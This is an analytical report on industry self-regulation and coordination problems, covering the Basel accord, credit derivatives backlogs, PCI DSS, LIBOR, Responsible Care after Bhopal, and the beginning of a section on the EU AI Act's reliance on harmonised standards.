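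A forum for such talks already existed. After the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, the central bank governors who met in Basel set up a committee of supervisors, now called the Basel Committee. In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, suggested to the governors that banks hold capital of at least 5% of their assets, but they rejected the idea. The committee went on comparing banks, but its members didn't agree on what counted as capital. The British thought subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after its other creditors, was comparable to shareholders' money. The Swiss had accepted hidden reserves since 1961.

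Britain and the United States then went ahead without the rest. In the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), dated 8 January, British supervisors announced that after three months of talks they and their American counterparts had agreed on proposals for a common measure of capital and a common minimum for banks in both countries. They hoped that Japan and the other large economies would follow. Japan joined later that year, and in December the Basel Committee agreed on a common framework. The pact had bypassed the committee, and Amrein thinks it greatly sped up the committee's own negotiations. The other members presumably didn't want Britain and the United States, home to two of the main financial centres, to settle the rules of international banking without them.

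The governors adopted the Basel accord in 1988. It required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. At least half of that had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' money and disclosed reserves. The accord weighted bonds issued by a bank's own government at zero, most home mortgages at 50% and loans to companies at 100%. A bank with $100 million of each therefore had $150 million of risk-weighted assets and needed $12 million of capital, including at least $6 million of core capital.

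People still disagree about whether the accord served safety or competition. Quillin, who has studied its politics, says it aimed both to make large banks sounder and to reduce the advantage that some regulators gave their own banks. The Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), the text of the pact, gives the convergence of national policies as its principal objective. The supervisors also said they were responding to growing demands from international banks. Firms seldom ask for a capital rule unless they expect it to bind their rivals, so this looks much like an assurance problem.

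The choice of 8% also suggests that competition mattered. According to Amrein, the committee had considered 10% in 1985 and 9% in 1987, and most banks already had ratios of 7% to 10%. French and Japanese banks fell short of the levels under discussion, and American and British banks could reach them only by counting subordinated debt, which the accord allowed. The negotiators reached agreement partly by choosing a number and a definition of capital that most banks could accept.

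Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had put the accord into effect by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism. A Basel Committee working group reported in 1999 that the average capital ratio of major banks in the large economies had risen from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though the group could not be sure how much of the rise was due to the accord.

The Cato Institute argues that the accord's risk weights made the financial system less stable. Loans to shaky and solid companies required the same capital, so a bank could earn more interest by switching to shaky borrowers without adding capital. That criticism is fair, and regulators later rewrote the weights. But banks would not necessarily have been safer with no common minimum, since the fear of losing business had already stopped countries from acting alone.

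### The credit derivatives backlog

A credit default swap is a kind of insurance on a bond. An investor pays a regular premium to a dealer, usually a large bank, and the dealer compensates the investor for the loss if the company that issued the bond defaults. According to *Credit Derivatives* (2007), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, the debt these contracts covered grew from nearly $1 trillion at the end of 2001 to over $34 trillion five years later.

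The dealers' paperwork did not keep up. To confirm a trade, a dealer typically wrote out the terms and faxed them to the customer, which compared them with its own records and faxed back a signed copy. In September 2005 the 14 largest dealers made around 130,000 trades and had 153,860 confirmations outstanding, 41% of them for more than 90 days. If a large company had defaulted, the two sides of a contract might have discovered only then that they had recorded different terms.

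Faxes were only part of the trouble. Hedge funds often wanted to leave a contract early, and the dealer who had sold it charged a fee for ending it. Passing the contract to somebody else was cheaper:

1. A fund buys protection from dealer A.
2. The fund transfers its side of the contract to dealer B without telling dealer A, although the contract requires dealer A's consent.
3. Dealer A still has the fund in its records as the other party.
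4. The next quarterly premium arrives from dealer B. Dealer A, perhaps 90 days late, works out what has happened and accepts the transfer.

Such transfers made up 13% of trading in September 2005 but 40% of the confirmations outstanding for more than 30 days. Dealer A could have refused to accept them, but the fund might then have taken its business to a dealer who accepted them without question. Regulators told GAO that this was a "collective action" problem, which no dealer could solve alone.

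The dealers already had standards. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, published a model transfer agreement in 2002 and guidance on good practice in 2004. An automated confirmation service opened in late 2003, but in 2004 firms still confirmed up to 85% of trades by hand. Regulators also knew about the backlog. American bank examiners noticed it at individual banks in late 2003, and the British regulator wrote to dealers about it in February 2005. But each regulator supervised only some of the dealers, and none knew the size of the total backlog.

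In September 2005 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in all 14 dealers and their supervisors from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. It acted as convenor and left the drafting to the industry. Shortly before the meeting, ISDA had issued a new protocol under which anyone transferring a contract would first get the original dealer's consent by email or other electronic means. In October the dealers sent the New York Fed a letter with target dates for reducing the backlog. They also agreed to give monthly figures to a data company, which passed only the totals to the regulators.

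| Date | Target for reducing confirmations over 30 days old | Actual reduction | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | – | – | 97,650 |
| January 2006 | 30% | 54% | 45,288 |
| April 2006 | 50% | 72% | 27,405 |
| June 2006 | 70% | 84% | 15,997 |
| October 2006 | – | 94% | 5,558 |

For some of the work, staff from two dealers simply sat in a room and went through their trades until they had confirmed nearly all of them. Dealers also pushed their customers onto automated systems, and the share of trades confirmed electronically rose from 46% to 85% in 13 months. Some customers hesitated to sign the ISDA protocol because they feared that dealers would be slow to consent, so the dealers promised to answer within two hours. By the end of November 2005, 2,000 firms had signed, and Finextra's *Credit derivatives dealers meet Fed targets* called the response a record for a voluntary initiative.

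The protocol also made violations easier to catch, at no cost to its users. Funds nearly always transferred their contracts to another dealer, so if a dealer took one without consent, the dealer on the other side of the contract was likely to catch them. The number of transfers still unconfirmed after 30 days fell from around 39,500 to around 940.

The dealers told GAO that the regulators' intervention had been instrumental and had brought automation forward, though they might have cleared the backlog anyway, since ISDA had begun work on the protocol before the meeting. Equity derivatives, which were not part of the 2005 effort, offer a rough comparison. *Isda AGM*, a Risk.net report from the association's annual meeting, gives the share of automatic confirmations as 62% for credit derivatives and 23% for equity derivatives. Equity contracts may have been harder to standardise, so the comparison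 is suggestive at best.

The dealers beat every target comfortably, so the targets may not have been very demanding. Still, the dealers had to report against fixed dates to all their supervisors at once, a method regulators could also try with AI companies. No dealer had to guess whether its rivals were making the same effort, because the monthly totals would have shown a general failure.

The number of old confirmations had risen again to 11,940 by March 2007, but by then four more dealers were reporting and monthly trading had grown by about 80%. A more serious limitation is that the 2005 effort covered records and settlement, not how much protection a firm could afford to sell. In 2008 the US government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had sold far more protection than it could cover. GAO told Congress the following year that no regulator yet had authority over everyone in the market.

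### Card data security

The New York Fed relied mainly on persuasion, with the dealers' supervisors present. Card networks can go further and make security a condition of doing business with them, because most shops need to accept Visa and Mastercard.

They had good reason to, because when a shop loses its customers' card details, the banks that issued the cards have to replace them and refund the fraud, so the shop doesn't bear most of the cost by default.

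At first, each card brand ran its own security programme, so a shop that took several brands had to prove much the same thing in several ways. A volunteer's dilemma can produce this kind of duplication when nobody coordinates. The brands agreed on a common text, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), in 2004. Two years later American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded a council to maintain it, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006) records. Among other things, PCI DSS forbids shops to keep a card's security code after a payment goes through and requires them to encrypt card numbers sent over public networks.

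The five brands share ownership of the council equally, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Founding Members*. The council writes the standard and approves the assessors who check it, but each brand enforces it separately. For Visa and Mastercard, the obligation passes down a chain of contracts:

1. The network admits banks on condition that they follow its rules.
2. A shop cannot join the network directly. It signs a contract with one of these banks, called an acquirer, which processes its card payments and requires it to follow PCI DSS.
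3. A large shop hires an assessor every year. A small one usually fills in a questionnaire about itself.
4. If the shop fails to comply, or thieves steal card data from it, the network charges the acquirer, and the acquirer recovers the money from the shop under their contract.
5. In the last resort the acquirer stops processing the shop's card payments.

American Express has often signed up shops itself, so its chain can be shorter.

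After hackers broke into the American retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected about $13 million from Genesco's two acquirers, which took the money from Genesco. The retailer sued Visa in 2013 to recover it. In December 2006 Visa had also announced that acquirers would pay between $5,000 and $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not shown compliance by set dates in 2007, and it offered $20 million in rewards to acquirers whose merchants complied early.

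Adoption was 12% in 2006, according to iTnews' *PCI DSS, five years on*, a retrospective from the council's side. Visa reported that more than three quarters of the largest American merchants complied by the end of 2007. The two figures may not cover quite the same merchants, but such a large rise within two years is hard to attribute to a change in attitudes to security. Merchants already knew about the risk, but the consequences of ignoring it had become more serious.

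It is much less clear whether the standard prevented many thefts. The American retailer Target was certified as compliant in September 2013, and about two months later hackers began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from it. Investigations after a breach provide only limited evidence for PCI DSS. Its defenders often say that these investigations find the company was not fully complying at the time, but an investigator who already knows that the defences failed will usually find some fault in them, and plenty of companies that have not been hacked have faults too. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that only 27.9% of organisations maintained full compliance in 2019. To show that PCI DSS works, someone would have to compare breach rates at similar companies that did and did not comply, but companies rarely publish the data this requires.

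The shop also chooses and pays its assessor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The assessor visits once a year, but the shop changes its systems every week. The networks showed that a gatekeeper can get a standard adopted quickly, but one that sees only certificates cannot quickly tell whether the shops are secure.

### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was meant to show what large banks would pay to borrow from one another. Each working day a panel of banks submitted estimates for various currencies and loan periods, and their trade association, the British Bankers' Association (BBA), published an average for each. Lenders worldwide used these averages to set interest rates, for instance by charging a company LIBOR plus two percentage points. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion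 depended on LIBOR.

Banks misreported their rates for two reasons. Traders held contracts whose value depended on the day's figure, and they asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's rate to shift it slightly. On a three-month contract for $1 billion, a change of one hundredth of a percentage point is worth about $25,000, and a large bank held many contracts. During the financial crisis, banks also reported rates that were too low, because a high rate would have suggested that other banks didn't trust them. Regulators call this lowballing.

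The authorities heard about lowballing early. On 11 April 2008 a Barclays employee told an analyst at the New York Fed that Barclays was under-reporting its rate and that he believed other banks were too. According to its *Explanatory Note*, the New York Fed then briefed other American agencies, met the BBA and drew up proposed reforms, including audits of the banks' submissions. On 1 June its president, Timothy Geithner, emailed the proposals to Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England. The Bank of England (2012) says that it forwarded them to the BBA two days later and that the BBA promised to take them into account.

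So the proposals ended up with the BBA, an association of the banks whose conduct was in question. Each public body had a reason to leave the decision there. The New York Fed regarded LIBOR as a London rate under British jurisdiction. The Bank of England had no regulatory responsibility for LIBOR and maintained that it was "not appropriate" for public authorities to determine the outcome of the BBA's review (*Further information and correspondence in relation to the BBA Libor Review*, 2012). The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the British regulator at the time, supervised the banks, but submitting rates to LIBOR was not a regulated activity. No public regulator oversaw the BBA's role in LIBOR as the SEC oversees FINRA.

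The BBA finished its review in December 2008. It proposed some improvements to the process, reached no conclusion about whether any bank had lowballed, and removed no bank from the panel.

An internal audit by the FSA (2013) later reviewed about 97,000 documents and emails from 2007 to 2009. The auditors found 74 sets of communications that referred to lowballing or could be read that way, including 26 that referred to it directly. They concluded that the FSA had focused too much on the BBA's responsibility for LIBOR and too little on its own. The FSA had general principles covering banks' conduct, even in unregulated activities, and eventually used them to fine Barclays £59.5 million in 2012. It could have asked individual banks about their submissions sooner.

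Several capable institutions knew something was wrong, passed information to one another, and treated the trade association as the body in charge. This is a fairly clear case of diffusion of responsibility, though in the FSA's defence, its senior staff spent much of 2008 trying to work out which banks were about to fail. The investigation that finally led to the fines began when an American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, contacted the FSA. According to the FSA, the authorities discovered the traders' manipulation only because they were looking into lowballing. Jones (2017), in *Britain to scrap Libor rate benchmark from end-2021*, reports that banks were fined billions of dollars.

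Martin Wheatley, who led the Treasury's review, recommended repairing LIBOR because he thought replacing it would risk financial instability and mass litigation. The BBA handed it over to a new administrator, and Britain began regulating it in April 2013. But banks had largely stopped making the loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure, and better supervision could not fix that underlying problem. In *The future of LIBOR* (2017), Bailey, the head of the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gave an extreme example. About a dozen banks submitted a rate for one combination of currency and loan period every working day of 2016, but together they made only fifteen loans of the relevant kind that year.

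The Federal Reserve had already convened the Alternative Reference Rates Committee to find a replacement for the dollar rate. The committee first met in November 2014 and spent 18 months reviewing the candidates. In June 2017 it chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which is calculated from a very large volume of actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds, not from estimates.

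People kept using LIBOR even when a better rate was available. Bailey said the most common reasons for staying with LIBOR were that others used it, the alternatives were less established, and contracts based on those alternatives were harder to trade. A bank that switched alone would have held contracts that few others wanted. US officials had warned as early as 2013 that banks might leave the LIBOR panels, but the committee's closing report, ARRC (2023), acknowledges that most users did not take this seriously.

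In a speech in July 2017, Bailey disclosed how much effort the FCA had put into persuading banks to keep submitting, and said that it would stop persuading or compelling them after the end of 2021. He had in mind the example of the Swiss, who had known for some time that one of their benchmark rates would not survive, but began serious work on its replacement only when they set a date for ending it. After the speech, many firms that had treated SOFR as a precaution began planning to use it.

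The committee had done useful work for nearly three years with little effect on the market. In 2005 the New York Fed could bring the main dealers together in one room, but LIBOR's users included homeowners, students and companies of every size, and no meeting could have collected promises from all of them. They needed to know that LIBOR would end whatever other users decided.

The panel for the main dollar rates continued past the original end date, until 30 June 2023. The extension mostly gave old contracts more time to run out, because American regulators had told banks to stop writing new LIBOR contracts after 2021. Without that instruction, the delay could have led everyone to ignore the next deadline. Three of the dollar rates then continued in an artificial form and were intended to end in September 2024, according to The Asian Banker's *Final reflections on the LIBOR transition*.

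Old contracts were the hardest part. The committee had estimated that some $200 trillion of contracts used dollar LIBOR. Most provided for LIBOR being unavailable for a few days, but not for its end. Many floating-rate bonds would have frozen at the last published rate, and many business loans would have jumped to a noticeably higher one. Changing the terms often required the consent of every lender or bondholder. ISDA wrote a protocol that let firms amend their derivatives contracts together, and the committee drafted replacement clauses for new loans and bonds. New York State in 2021 and Congress in 2022 passed laws that supplied a replacement rate for contracts that nobody could amend.

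Replacing LIBOR cost the private sector billions of dollars and took millions of hours of work. ARRC thinks much of that effort would have been unnecessary if the original contracts had named a workable fallback. It also advises firms to judge any new benchmark for themselves. LIBOR's own administrator had attested that LIBOR met the international principles for benchmarks. In 2023, the international body that wrote those principles found that several newer rates fell short of them, even though the rates' administrators and the auditors they had hired had vouched for the rates.

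## The chemical industry: Responsible Care after Bhopal

When chemical manufacturers wrote their own safety codes in the 1980s, they had only trade associations that any company could leave, and no gatekeeper like the card networks. Other industries have copied the resulting programme, Responsible Care. Economists have been able to test it with unusually good data because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions.

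### One company's accident, every company's reputation

In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about twenty tons of methyl isocyanate, a lethal gas. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) reports that at least 3,000 people died and some 200,000 were injured, though some later estimates of the deaths are several times higher. The accident also lowered the share prices of chemical firms that had no connection to the plant, according to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003).

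Some companies already knew that the public judged them together. In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured what people thought of it at different distances from its plants. Within six kilometres, people had opinions about Dow itself. Farther away, their opinion of Dow matched their opinion of the chemical industry, so the good behaviour of Dow's plants made practically no difference (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop 2004, *Responsible Care*).

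This gave large firms a reason to care how their competitors ran their plants. Lenox compares the industry's reputation to a shared fishery, which tempts its users to free ride. The temptation is greatest for small firms, which few people have heard of. A company like DuPont has so much to lose if the industry's reputation suffers that it may gain from protecting it even if others free ride.

### Canada goes first

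The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association (CCPA) began with a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions in 1979. A dozen members signed it in 1983, and the association then asked all the others to sign. Several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement after an accident to decide whether the company had taken enough care. Moffet and colleagues think many firms also worried that others would not do their share, which is an assurance problem.

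Canadian courts look at an industry's normal practice when they decide whether a company was diligent. In 1996 an Alberta court endorsed a settlement that required Prospec Chemicals to pay a $100,000 fine and get certified to ISO 14001, a voluntary standard.

Bhopal and a 1984 poll that showed wide distrust of the industry ended the hesitation. That year the CCPA made commitment to the statement a condition of membership. Its members also expected new laws. The federal government was reviewing its powers over toxic substances, and Canadian executives had watched regulations multiply in the United States. Jean Bélanger, the CCPA's president and a former civil servant, warned that a mistrusted industry could face "harsh and perhaps unmanageable restrictions". Chemical firms in other countries faced much the same public anger but did not act first. Moffet and colleagues give most of the credit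 to Bélanger and to a few chief executives of large companies who pushed their peers to agree.

Experts from the member companies then drafted six codes, covering chemicals from research through manufacture and transport to waste. A panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed each code, usually through six or seven drafts. The finished codes had 152 elements, and a new member had three years to put them into practice. Chief executives met every quarter in regional groups to report their progress to one another. Large companies taught smaller ones how to control emissions, despite some unease about helping competitors.

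The association could demand all this because membership brought information, contacts and some influence with government. Once the codes were normal practice, a company that quit would also have had trouble explaining its decision to a court. By 1998 only two members had left over the programme. The CCPA asked one to leave because it was not consulting the public, and the other left because it disagreed with the programme's advertising.

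Between 1992 and 1999, CCPA members cut their emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% while their output grew. But by then the government had required companies to report their releases, started its own voluntary reduction programme, and set legal targets for some substances. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the codes contributed to the cut.

### The American version

King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the chemical industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership the following year. Its six codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and customers'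 safe use of products.

Like ISO 14001, the codes specified what firms should manage but not what level of performance they should reach. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of wastes and releases but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by their chief executives. At first only a consultant saw individual firms' scores, according to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*. In 1996 the ACC gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began naming the slowest firms to a committee of its board. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The ACC expelled nobody, although some firms reportedly resigned under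 pressure.

Strict enforcement would have been difficult. The American Chemistry Council depended on its members' dues, and a firm that disliked the codes could stop paying. American competition law also limits the penalties that rivals can impose on each other. The stockbrokers' association avoided both problems because a federal law backed its rules, but the chemical manufacturers had not asked for such a law.

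Outsiders could easily test some of the programme's promises. Members had to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

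The distributors who buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them were much stricter with one another. Their association adopted a code in 1991, made outside checks compulsory, and expelled three companies in 1995 and later nine more that refused an inspection. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept this, because Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit their distributors. A distributor with a dozen suppliers faced a dozen audits, so a single inspection that all of them would accept saved it trouble. The manufacturers acted as gatekeepers, much as card networks do with shops, and were more willing to impose a standard on the firms they sold to than on each other. Nash knew of no study of whether the distributors' code made anyone safer, but all 16 manufacturers in an earlier interview study had begun auditing the carriers that moved their chemicals.

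### Doing just enough to keep the law away

Shared reputation explains why firms would want a programme, but not how demanding they would make it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers an answer. In its economic model, people who want cleaner air can campaign for a law, but campaigning takes time and money. Firms can discourage a campaign by cleaning up voluntarily before it begins.

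A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic:

1. A law would bring the residents near some chemical plants a benefit worth 10.
2. Campaigning for it would cost them 3, so they would end up 7 better off.
3. If the firms voluntarily make cuts that are worth 7 to the residents, a campaign is no longer worth the trouble.
4. The firms avoid the rest of the cuts that the law would have demanded, and the expense of lobbying against it.

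If campaigning cost the residents only 1, the firms would have to offer cuts worth 9. If it cost more than 10, the firms could safely do nothing. A disaster like Bhopal lowers the cost of campaigning, since people are already angry and reporters are asking questions, so the model predicts that firms will offer more after one. The residents in the example are no worse off than they would have been with the law, because they save the cost of getting it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett worked out the conditions under which voluntary restraint leaves everyone at least as well off.

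A test of the model on American data about toxic releases used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases more where the threat was greater, as the model predicts. But places with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors and employees who complain to their managers, and either could explain the cuts.

Canadian manufacturers behaved in some ways as the model suggests. CCPA officials credit Responsible Care with making the government more willing to accept voluntary commitments on benzene, and the association's reporting scheme may have helped keep the national register of emissions less intrusive than the American one. Critics also complained that the association cited the programme when lobbying against stronger government powers over toxic substances. But the CCPA made emissions reporting compulsory for members in 1993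 and added outside verification in 1994. Moffet and colleagues note that the programme kept developing even as public pressure for regulation declined. Firms that cared only about preventing a law would have had little reason to allow this.

The model also assumes that residents can see what the firms have done. If they can't, a convincing promise may prevent legislation as well as a real cut in pollution would, and it costs much less. Whether members actually reduced their pollution is therefore an important test.

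### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register of factories' toxic emissions, to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Because large plants release more and some products are dirtier to make, they estimated, for each year, what a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally release, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

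In 1990, 130 of the firms belonged to the programme. Firms were more likely to belong if they were large, concentrated on chemicals, or had names that business students recognised, which fits the idea that such firms had the most to lose from a bad collective reputation. But dirtier firms were also more likely to belong, even compared with others in the same line of business. Some may have joined for legal protection, since a company that has followed its industry's code can more easily argue after an accident that it was not negligent. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may instead have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

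In one of King and Lenox's estimates, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points between the late 1980s and the period after the programme started, while the rate for members rose by about 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar firms. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting, unmeasured differences between firms, but this method compares each firm with itself, so the result depends on the few that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster, and less sure that it had slowed them down.

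A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, tried harder to separate the programme's effect from differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't. It looked for instruments, which are factors that make a firm more likely to be a member but don't directly affect how much its plants pollute. One was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since such a firm had not joined for the sake of the programme. The study's final estimate, based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution from all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

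That is a surprisingly large effect for a programme that asked firms to pollute less, and it depends on the instruments. For example, if long-standing members of the association tended to own older plants that were harder to clean up, and the other variables did not fully account for this, the estimate would attribute to the programme pollution that was due to the plants. The safer conclusion is that two studies with different methods found no reduction in pollution.

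The industry's reputation did better. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. King later wrote that the programme had raised chemical firms' share prices by easing public worry about chemical production. Ordinary people may have been harder to win over, since Canadian polls in 1999 still showed little confidence in the industry.

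King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of pollution instead of reducing the pollution itself. Chemical firms lack the check that fishermen face, who soon run out of fish if they protect a shared reputation for careful fishing but go on overfishing.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The results for accidents seem to be different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

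Responsible Care members had more accidents than non-members in the raw figures, so the study's result depends on an estimate of how many accidents members would have had without the programme. The numbers are in the slides for a talk on the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*.

| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members' plants, recorded | 1.12 |
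| Members' plants, recorded | 1.59 |
| Members' plants, estimated with the programme | 1.32 |
| Members' plants, estimated without the programme | 4.31 |

The 69.3% figure implies that without Responsible Care, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as other chemical plants. They may well have been more dangerous, since large and polluting firms were more likely to join, but that is a large difference. The data included only 304 accidents, and the main result was significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5%.

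The instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. The law was going to require firms to reduce these pollutants anyway, so promising to do so under Responsible Care added little to their obligations. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that equipment for cleaning air as it leaves a plant does nothing to prevent explosions inside it. That is plausible, though a firm that handles many hazardous air pollutants may also run riskier processes. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 2.99 from the first. Even the smaller reduction would have saved an estimated $180 million a year.

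Membership could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion destroys a company's property, raises its insurance premiums and kills its workers, so the workers have good reason to cooperate with a safety campaign. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think that safety depends a good deal on managers' attention, and a chief executive who has to sign a yearly report and discuss it with other chief executives is likely to be more attentive. Cutting emissions, by contrast, often requires a firm to spend money on new equipment or a redesigned process, for the benefit of people outside the firm. Many of the pollutants on the register were also unregulated, so firms saved little by releasing less of them.

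The effect on accidents may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction among members. They suggest that the programme may have helped mainly its early members, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### Outside auditors

Responsible Care had no compulsory outside checks in the United States for most of the period these studies cover. Starting in 1994, firms could ask for a review, and about half had done so by July 2000. A consultant hired by the ACC put together the review team, mostly from industry managers and invited outsiders, and the firm under review decided who saw the report. The reviewers confirmed that a firm had, for instance, a plan for dealing with a chemical spill on the road, but they did not judge whether the plan would work.

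Criticism from researchers had some influence on the changes that followed. Terry Yosie, the ACC vice-president who ran the programme, said the association was taking the research seriously, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In 2002 the association replaced the codes with a single management system and approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. Firms had to obtain certificates between 2005 and 2007 and renew them every three years. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King praised the industry for responding constructively after some initial resistance, and wrote that newer research seemed to show the changes were helping.

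Later evidence has been less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the requirement began. It found no discernible effect of certification on emissions among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. An early draft had reported a reduction, but the published version did not. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

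The audits may have brought a modest improvement that doesn't show in these results, because serious accidents are rare and the data stop only a few years after certification began. But the audits also had a weakness in their design. They followed the model of ISO 14001, in which a company sets its own goals and normally pays its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

### What the law did

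Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after Bhopal and a 1985 leak at another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia. A factory must report its releases if it has at least ten full-time employees and makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses 10,000 pounds in some other way. The law makes these figures public so that neighbours, newspapers and investors can compare one plant with another, but it does not limit the releases.

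The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade that King and Lenox studied. Non-members accounted for the faster decline after 1990, so Responsible Care is unlikely to explain it. King and Lenox suggest, however, that the programme may have contributed by drawing attention to the firms outside it. Public reporting probably contributed too, as may have new air pollution rules and better technology. Nobody can compare emissions before and after the emissions register began with much confidence, because the figures come from the register.

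The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, issued the main federal rule on chemical accidents, its process safety standard, in 1992. Plants that hold large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals must study what could go wrong, maintain critical equipment, and review the risks before changing a process. OSHA can inspect them and impose fines. The studies of Responsible Care compare members with non-members under the same federal law, so they can't be used to work out how many accidents the rule prevented. But the rule could help explain why membership made no detectable difference in later years, since non-members by then had to do much of what the programme called for.

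*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. If American firms had hoped to avoid regulation, they were largely disappointed, although the rules might have been stricter or arrived sooner without the programme. For people who live near the plants, regulation may be the more useful result. The voluntary code had shown that large firms could operate under certain practices, which makes it harder to argue that a law requiring them is unworkable.

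King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where the operators' own institute inspects plants. A scholar of the institute called the federal nuclear regulator its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its findings on a plant to the regulator, which ordered one shutdown. Nuclear operators were fewer and competed less, so their system might not have suited chemical firms even with a similar regulator behind it. But the chemical association had no one to whom it could refer members that ignored the codes, and for years it could not reliably identify them. King and Lenox could compare members' emissions only because a law required every plant to report them, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

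## The EU AI Act: a law that waited for its standards

American chemical manufacturers wrote their codes first, and federal rules later regulated much of what the codes covered. For artificial intelligence, the European Union wrote the law first. Its AI Act of 2024 set deadlines for companies to comply but left most of the technical detail to standards that did not exist yet. The standards came late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that depended on them.

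### How Europe divides the work

Since 1985, many EU product laws have contained only "essential requirements", which say what a product must achieve in general terms. The detail goes into harmonised standards:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard from one of the recognised European standards bodies, such as CEN and CENELEC.
2. The body's experts write the standard, and its national members comment and vote on it.
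3. The Commission checks the text against the law and the request.
4. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A company that follows the cited standard then gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The standard remains voluntary, but a company that ignores it has to prove compliance some other way.

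This arrangement combines a government's authority with a standards body's expertise, but each has to wait for the other. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it can monitor the drafting and reject the result but may not interfere with the technical content. Seven Commission officials observe the AI committee but cannot vote.

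The AI Act needs harmonised standards mainly for "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone systems for uses such as hiring, education and border control, and others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make the systems accurate, robust and secure.

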